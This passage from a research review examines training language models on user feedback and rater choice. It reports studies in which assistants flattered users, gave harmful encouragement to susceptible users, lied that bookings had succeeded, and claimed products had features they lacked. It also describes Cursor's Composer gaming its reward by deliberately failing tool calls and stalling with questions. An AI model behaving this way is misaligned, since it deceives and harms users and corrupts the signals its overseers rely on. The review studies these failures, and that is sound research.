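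OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But according to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, and management went ahead because users in the A/B tests came back more often.

If the Times is right, users' reactions also influenced ChatGPT through the choice of which version to release. A company that builds several versions and releases the one people return to most is selecting for whatever brings them back. This would still happen if the company removed the thumbs reward from training.

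Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem isn't specific to one update or company. As the previous section described, Claude's users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations in which they seemed to adopt false beliefs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same when a conversation risked replacing the user's moral judgement or taking over a personal decision. They also used artificial requests to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. A conventional reward model may therefore do little to offset the influence of users' approval. The researchers add that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case their ratings accurately reflect what they want and the disagreement is about what is good for them.

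### Hearts as a reward at Meta

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the company's assistant that differed only in the weight given to a reward based on the hearts users add to messages. OpenAI's accounts do not include a comparison of this kind.

The researchers first trained a model to predict hearts on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation and a label showing whether the user had added a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers over-represented those messages to make up 10% of the examples. This inflates the predictions. If the other examples were a random sample, a predicted chance of 50% would mean a real chance of about 0.9%. The inflation doesn't matter for training, which depends only on which answer is more likely to get a heart.

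Next, they checked the predictions against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to get hearts. Across these versions, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured in tests on real users.

In the final step, the researchers combined this score with scores from two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each of the three models scored answers to its own set of requests. For example, the safety model scored answers to requests designed to provoke harmful replies, and the heart model scored answers to requests from ordinary users. The assistant wrote four answers to each request, and training reinforced the one with the best score. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3.

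Meta then gave each version at least a million live prompts. The changes in helpfulness below come from the reward model, not from users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 10,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.8 | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger increase in hearts, 28%, is clearly real. The smaller one, 9.7%, has a margin of error from 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

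Users often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version of the assistant trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason and said goodbye again at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

These farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If messages containing "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% more hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the assistant's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. A warmer tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, or it may be a less obvious way to get hearts without improving the conversation. Heart counts can't distinguish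 between the two, and Meta did not report whether the people who got the warmer assistant were better off or used it for longer.

The heart model also penalised justified refusals, since people rarely add a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. For the goodbyes, they suggest counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. That seems more promising than adjusting the weights, because an unnecessary goodbye would then gain nothing from a high heart score.

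### Harm to a small group

An average can also hide a change that affects very few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this before the GPT-4o episode in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. Some of the simulated users approved of answers that encouraged them in a harmful choice. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly.

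A company that tracks average approval might mistake this for progress. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 users are susceptible in this way, and the share of them who approve of the assistant's answers rises from 50% to 90%. Overall approval then rises by 0.8 percentage points if nothing changes for the other users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem, because they contained none of the cues that trigger it.

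Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a simulated booking service, however, it led the assistant to deceive users in a different way. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, so the assistant had learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When the filter removed conversations containing those lies, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking.

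The study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would react, and the model was small by today's standards. At first they gave it descriptions that implied which users were easily led, but the effect persisted when they removed those hints. Their comparison with paid raters is still useful. A model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages can reveal which tricks will work on that person.

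### Ratings given too early

The assistant's false claim to have made a booking earned approval because the user rated it before finding out that there was no booking. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collecting ratings later would produce a better assistant. Its main example was a shopping adviser that could see the details of three products. The customer, who might need a television with an 8K screen, for example, could see very little of this information and had to ask.

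The researchers trained one adviser on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had chosen a product and learned whether it met the requirement. A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings. The researchers then had 200 people on Prolific talk to one adviser or the other.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
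|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. The adviser trained on immediate ratings left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two products had an 8K screen when neither did. Yet people rated the two advisers almost equally at the end of the conversation. An A/B test that ended at that point, like the one OpenAI relied on, would have missed this harm.

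Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the rater has to predict the outcome. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction by exaggerating. Exaggeration no longer helps the adviser once the rater knows the outcome. The researchers argue that this holds even if the outcome is simulated imperfectly, as long as the adviser's words can't affect it.

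Shopping is an easy case, however, because the requirement was a single fact, the researchers chose it for the participants, and the outcome was available immediately. The effect of a few months of ibuprofen on one person's blood pressure is harder to simulate.

### Learning from the next message

Users' written replies can reveal a fault sooner than an outcome does. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on them without first sorting complaints from other messages, the step that seems to have gone wrong in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The model works out how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer, first without the user's next message and then with it. The difference is the training signal:

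signal = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

For example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. If the model gave the extra words a probability of 60% before the complaint and 15% after it, the signal is log(0.15/0.60) = −1.4, so training makes those words less likely. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities should be similar, and training changes little. The researchers' examples show this pattern.

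Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Its scores rose by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five measures of following instructions, writing, reasoning and knowledge. When the model was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.4 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one test of general requests but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding problems.

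These are modest gains from free data that most companies already have. But none of the five measures tests for flattery, so they can't show whether the method avoids the problem GPT-4o had. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users' replies might also reward evasive or unsafe answers, and that the method can't distinguish a reasonable correction from an attempt at manipulation.

The same method can adapt a separate model to each user, which would avoid imposing one person's tastes on everyone. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. The language model that played the user also judged the answers, so this is weak evidence about real users. Training on one person's approval also makes it easier for a model to learn that person's weaknesses.

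Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, report much larger gains in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They had a small Llama model rewrite its answers in response to users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also summarised each user's past conversations into a short profile of that person's preferences. An AI judge simulated how each user would rate the model's answers against ChatGPT's original ones. Training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%.

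Most of that gain didn't depend on the feedback. In a control experiment, the model was given neither the user's reply nor its own earlier attempt when it generated new answers, and training on those answers raised the win rate to 46.3%. The feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points. On two standard tests that involve no particular user, it added only about one point.

The researchers also used a general reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that were worse than the original. Training on users' replies raised their measure of user preference by 23.4 points with this filter, but by only 2.5 points without it.

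Ten people who had not written the requests judged 500 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model to the original about 73% of the time. Because they compared it with the original model rather than the control, the result doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. Training on remarks about mistakes in mathematics raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the remarks came from simulated users. The researchers took the location of each mistake from an existing set of human corrections, and ordinary users might not have been able to locate the mistakes themselves.

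None of these experiments took place in a live product. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations. That is plausible, but such a model would also have repeated chances to learn what pleases people, as happened in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

### Code that users keep

The best evidence from live products comes from programming, where users can see what they are getting and often run it straight away. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the suggestions on whether people accept them. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

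0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. This discourages suggestions that users are unlikely to accept, which a reward for acceptances alone would not do. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions for one and a half to two hours, and trains the model again.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

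Acceptance can still be a poor measure of quality. GitHub originally designed Copilot, its coding assistant, to maximise its acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, to account for users who later change their minds. GitHub uses these figures to choose between versions of Copilot but doesn't say that they enter the training reward, so Copilot is better evidence about measuring quality than about training on user feedback.

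Cursor uses people's later reactions to train Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. The company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and runs its standard tests before release. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have reduced the complaints. Cursor gives no margins of error.

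Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to one of its tools, such as the file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

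Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that models have a harder time exploiting loopholes in a live product, because people trying to finish a job will complain. This is a fair point about code, where a programmer soon notices that an assistant keeps asking questions instead of editing. It doesn't apply to flattery, because someone who enjoys an assistant's praise has no reason to complain.

### How many faults users must notice

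The products that improved and the ones that went wrong differ in many ways, including their reward weights and the tests they ran before release. But much of the contrast comes down to how many faults users discover before the company records their reaction. Suppose approval earns 1 and disapproval costs 1. A reassuring but wrong answer earns 0.8 on average when users miss the fault and loses 1 when they discover it. A sound but drier answer earns 0.5. If users discover a share d of the faults in time, the wrong answer earns

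0.8(1 − d) − d = 0.8 − 1.8d

Training favours the sound answer once users catch more than one in six mistakes (d > 1/6). If they catch only 5%, the wrong answer scores 0.71 and beats the sound one by a wide margin.

Programmers will probably notice when code fails to run, but they may miss a security flaw that stays hidden for months, and keeping the code that long would count as approval. Cursor says its users now respond within an hour of an edit, but it expects that as tasks get longer, feedback will be less frequent and will cover more complete work. This should help users judge whether the whole job succeeded, although they will have more code to check.

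The share is probably close to zero for the reassuring answer about ibuprofen. Asking for a rating a week later would help only for users who had measured their blood pressure by then.

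## Training experiments that change the raters

The GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to show how much the choice of raters matters. A cleaner test would keep the requests, answers and instructions the same and change only the raters. Few experiments do this, but a short calculation shows what results to expect.

### From a pool of raters to a model's behaviour

Suppose 40% of contractors and 90% of experts prefer the cautious answer about ibuprofen to the friendly one. In a pool with four contractors for every expert, the share who prefer the cautious answer is

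0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

The reward model then gives both answers the same score. If the pool is half contractors and half experts, 65% prefer the cautious answer, and its score is higher by ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points.

How far the assistant follows that lead depends on the penalty that keeps it close to the starting model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the chance that the assistant gives answer y is

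π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the chance that the starting model gives that answer, r(y) is the answer's reward score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 100%. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the make-up of the pool has these effects:

| Contractors in the pool | Raters who prefer the cautious answer | Its lead in the reward model | How often the assistant gives it, β = 1 | How often the assistant gives it, β = 0.1 |
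|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the assistant gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, differences in score count ten times as much, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 65% of raters prefer one answer and 35% prefer the other, the odds go from 1.86 to 1 to 488 to 1. The reward model gives the majority's answer a higher score, and training pushes the assistant to give that answer nearly every time, although about a third of the raters would have chosen the other one.

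Changing the raters therefore matters most on requests where the pool is almost evenly split. Replacing one contractor in eight with an expert turns the second pool into the third and, at β = 0.1, raises the cautious answer from 50% to 88%. Replacing all the remaining contractors in the half-and-half pool changes almost nothing.

The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the cautious answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, training with the half-and-half pool raises the rate to 83% at β = 0.1 but only to 1.8% at β = 1. If it never does, the rate stays at zero whichever pool of raters is used.

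These figures assume that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model learns the raters' split exactly, and that training runs until it reaches the best balance, so they are not forecasts. Real training often stops earlier. A reward model can also exaggerate a split, as one did on MultiPref when it scored pairs the raters disagreed on as decisively as pairs they agreed on.

### New raters from the same pool

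OpenAI tested a mild change of raters during the InstructGPT project. The researchers split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models that each left out a different group. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time (±0.4 points) and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time (±0.9). Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted the choices of contractors it hadn't learned from nearly as well as another contractor's choices would have.

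A loss of 2.8 points suggests that it matters little which individuals a developer hires, as long as it hires and instructs them in the same way. The team had about 40 people, so each group had only about eight, and all of them had worked from the same guidelines. The test does not show what would happen if the left-out group were physicians or the customers who wrote the requests.

The loss can be larger when raters have distinct tastes. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on ratings of research ideas, including ratings by the language models Haiku, Gemini and Terra. A reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 9.0 percentage points better than one trained on Terra's ratings. The same comparison for Gemini showed a gap of 8.4 points. The gap between two human raters could well be smaller, because people probably contradict themselves more than language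 models do, which would make their tastes harder for a reward model to learn.

### Separate models for separate groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on groups of people. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers.

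All the requests concerned gender, and many were hostile. An open model without safety training wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The raters therefore saw far more offensive material than most contractors do.

The groups differed modestly. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, so if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of the men would. By the same calculation, if half of the liberals called an answer emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would, and if half of the White participants did, about 59% of Black participants would. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

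Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model, and took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

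| Models compared | Trait | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The effects appeared only in the trait being rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no clear difference to emotional awareness, and changing which group rated emotional awareness made no clear difference to toxicity.

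The researchers gave the same models a general-knowledge test, which serves as a rough check for random variation between training runs because the ratings should not have affected knowledge. The two versions of a single model in a contrast scored up to 2.9 points apart, but the average difference across all seven models was less than one point in each contrast. Random variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for average differences of 3.5 to 5 points.

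Random variation between raters is harder to rule out, because all seven models learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and at five answers each they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Each person also saw a random selection of answers. If the White participants' ratings were reduced to the same number, the two training sets would share no more than about a third of their answers, so the models would have learned from different answers as well as from different people. Training two models on ratings from separate random samples of White participants would show how large a gap random variation alone produces, but Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

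In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women gave higher toxicity ratings than men, and the model trained on their ratings was less toxic. Liberals and White participants were less likely to rate an answer as emotionally aware, and the models trained on their ratings scored higher on emotional awareness. The groups may therefore differ more in how strictly they rate than in what they mean by toxicity or empathy.

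The lower-scoring models also may not have been worse for the people whose ratings trained them. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness. Two experts checked its judgments on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time on average, but the participants did not judge the finished models. Black participants might have given the model trained on their ratings a higher score than GPT-4o-mini did. The requests and models were also unusual, so changing the raters could have much less effect on a safety-trained assistant answering everyday questions.

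### How the ratings are combined

The same experiment varied several technical choices as well as the raters, and most of those choices made a bigger difference to toxicity.

| Change | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
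| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information about safety, which majority votes and consensus filters discard. Differences in the amount of data are a simpler explanation for some of the gap. Keeping every toxicity rating gives 5,475 judgements, while a majority vote leaves one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so the unanimous set had only about 260. Training on so few examples would probably change a model little, however good they were. The two-point scale also had less data because the researchers dropped the neutral ratings.

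The averaged ratings give a fairer test because averaging, like a majority vote, leaves one label per answer. Averaging cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and clearly more than a majority vote (0.158), so the amount of data can't be the main reason for the gap between the two single-label methods. If two people call an answer mildly toxic and a third calls it extremely toxic, the average moves towards the third person's view, while the majority label stays at mildly toxic.

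With about three raters and five options, however, there was often no majority. Three people could easily choose three different ratings, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. That may be why the majority vote did little better than picking one person's rating at random, which cut toxicity by 0.146. A vote among ten people on a yes-or-no question would discard much less of the raters' input.

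### What the answers let raters teach

Raters can teach a model only about differences between the answers they see. For example, someone who has lost a relative might want a reply that draws on their faith. If every available answer is secular, their choice reflects some other preference, such as one for shorter answers.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared people's preferences with the answers language models give. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India sets of answers to everyday requests. The answers varied along two dimensions that researchers often use to compare societies: traditional versus secular values, and survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression (individual autonomy). People's preferences varied widely along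 both dimensions in every country. The answers of 21 language models in English clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets, on average, included at least one traditional answer. Raters with traditional values could express those values only in these sets. The share rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model for all four answers at once and instructed it to "represent diverse values".

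One experiment tested the effect on training by having GPT-4o play four raters with opposing values, who responded to requests from PRISM. By design, each rater always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, which is about as extreme as a change of raters can be. Even so, models fine-tuned on independently written answers beat the original model only about half the time when GPT-4o compared them on the chosen value. Using answers from 21 different models instead of one did not solve the problem. With deliberately varied answers, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

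GPT-4o both supplied the choices and judged the results, so the win rates don't show what people would think of the models. The comparison between the two kinds of answers is still fair because the same model judged both. A developer who hires a more varied pool of raters but keeps generating answers in the usual way may therefore pay for opinions that can't show up in the data.

### Raters from one country

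The team used varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and completed training and attention checks. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Because the dataset records who made each choice, other researchers can train a model on the choices of raters from one country.

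In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons made by Indian and Brazilian raters. They gave each trained model 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the average scores with those from an earlier survey of managers in each country. Training on Indian raters brought the model moderately closer to the Indian profile. Training on Brazilian raters did not bring it closer to the Brazilian profile, even though it used more comparisons than the Indian training.

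The researchers got better results with their own data, which they made by having language models turn the survey answers of 100 people from each country into dilemmas. Each dilemma had one answer that fitted the person's views and one that opposed them. Training on these dilemmas reduced the model's distance from the country's profile by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. In a blind test, Indian evaluators found the resulting model more typical of Indian values than the one trained on Community Alignment in 62% of comparisons. Brazilian evaluators were almost evenly divided, at 52%.

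The two datasets came from different people, but they also differed in nearly every other way. In the synthetic data, the two answers in every pair differ on a value, whereas a Community Alignment rater may be choosing between two travel itineraries. The better results could come entirely from the clearer contrast between answers.

Two further results suggest that respondents' nationality accounts for only part of the improvement. For India, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the procedure with invented personas instead of real survey answers. This reduced the distance by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of survey-based data. The models trained for different countries also varied only about 18% as much as the real country profiles. Much of the gain may therefore have been a shift common to all the models, perhaps because they were all trained on dilemmas about values. A different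 training method, which imitates the preferred answers without using the rejected ones, kept 30% of the variation between countries.

Matching a country's average is also a low bar, because it ignores differences within the country. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested six open models before and after training on German or Mexican answers to the World Values Survey. They then asked the models to answer four other survey questions, on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, as people of various ages, levels of education and so on. Their score combines three measures, each from 0 to 1:

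fidelity = (accuracy × variation × structure)^(1/3)

Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers. Variation measures whether the groups differ from each other as much as they do in the survey, and structure measures whether the right groups differ. A model that gives every Mexican the average Mexican answer can be quite accurate, but it scores 0 for variation and so 0 overall.

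Neither country's data improved fidelity on average. Within the target country, fidelity fell by 0.021 after training on German data and by 0.010 after training on Mexican data, though it rose for some models and questions. When the models wrote full answers, Mexican training moved their average 0.037 closer to Mexico's, but German training moved it 0.087 further from Germany's. In both countries, training also made demographic groups more alike.

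The loss of variation is expected, because the training examples gave the country's typical answer to each question, much as a majority label does. No one in this study rated a model's answers, so it is only indirect evidence about human feedback. It does show that training a model on data from a country can fail to make it resemble that country even on average, and that a model can move closer to the average while representing the variation among the country's people less well.

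### Paid raters, users and instructions

One might expect paid raters and users to judge flattery differently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for flattery in Anthropic's crowd-worker data, Chatbot Arena's votes and Community Alignment. They kept conversations in which the user made a claim, then had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user.

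| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less | More agreeable answer chosen, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment raters | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure the preference by subtracting the "less" column from the "more" column, which gives 10.6 points for the crowd workers and 8.6 for the visitors. The 2-point gap between the groups comes from the number of ties. When one answer was more agreeable, the two groups chose it equally often.

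The two groups did differ on mistaken moral claims and claims about other people. For these claims, the visitors' margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowd workers and −2.3 for Community Alignment. The visitors were judging answers to their own claims, which could explain their preference. But some categories in this breakdown may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points.

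Community Alignment's raters may value agreement less, or they may have had less reason to show a preference for it in this dataset. The answers they compared came from one model and differed in the values they expressed, while Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models. The requests and instructions also differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, and doing so would not have separated these causes.

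Training could amplify even a weak preference. In the formula above, a 59% preference for the more agreeable answer becomes 97% at β = 0.1 if nothing else distinguishes the answers. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right, but a reward model may not learn to distinguish those cases from ones where the user was wrong.

The researchers isolated the effect of instructions, using an LLM judge as the rater. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge favour flattery. For each value, they wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that played it down, then trained a small Llama model with each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. For values chosen at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it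 in others.

Changing the wording of the rubric, with the same judge and starting model, shifted behaviour by about three points. Replacing one demographic group of raters with another shifted it by about three to five points in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. The scales and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer who changes vendors and rewrites the guidelines in the same month will struggle to tell which change affected the model.

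### Experts against crowd workers

The most direct test of whether developers should use experts or crowd workers would be to train one model on each group's labels for the same answers. Published examples are hard to find, and Jha's study of MultiPref did not train a reward model. Suitable data is scarce. Of the four datasets Jha examined, PRISM has only one rater per conversation, and HelpSteer2 does not identify who gave each score.

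A researcher could use MultiPref to test the effect of changing the raters while keeping the requests, answers, instructions and amount of data the same. They would train four reward models, two on separate sets of expert labels and two on separate sets of crowd labels. If the two expert models differed from each other as much as they differed from the crowd models, the choice between experts and crowd workers would matter little.

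The effect should be larger when the two groups' majorities favour different answers. In the fiction study described earlier, trained writers chose the chatbot's passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. At β = 0.1, a model trained on the writers' choices would almost never write in the chatbot's style, while one trained on the readers' choices would do so 94% of the time.

The choice of rater pool matters much less when most outsiders and most experts favour the same answer. On questions as hard as GPQA's, the earlier estimate was that outsiders would pick the right one of two answers 56% of the time and experts 77%. If the reward model learned those rates exactly, the assistant would give the right answer 92% of the time after training on outsiders and almost always after training on experts. But learning a 56% preference takes far more ratings than learning a 77% one,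 because a small sample can easily favour the wrong answer. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough that only 40% of outsiders choose correctly, an assistant trained on their ratings would be right 1.7% of the time.
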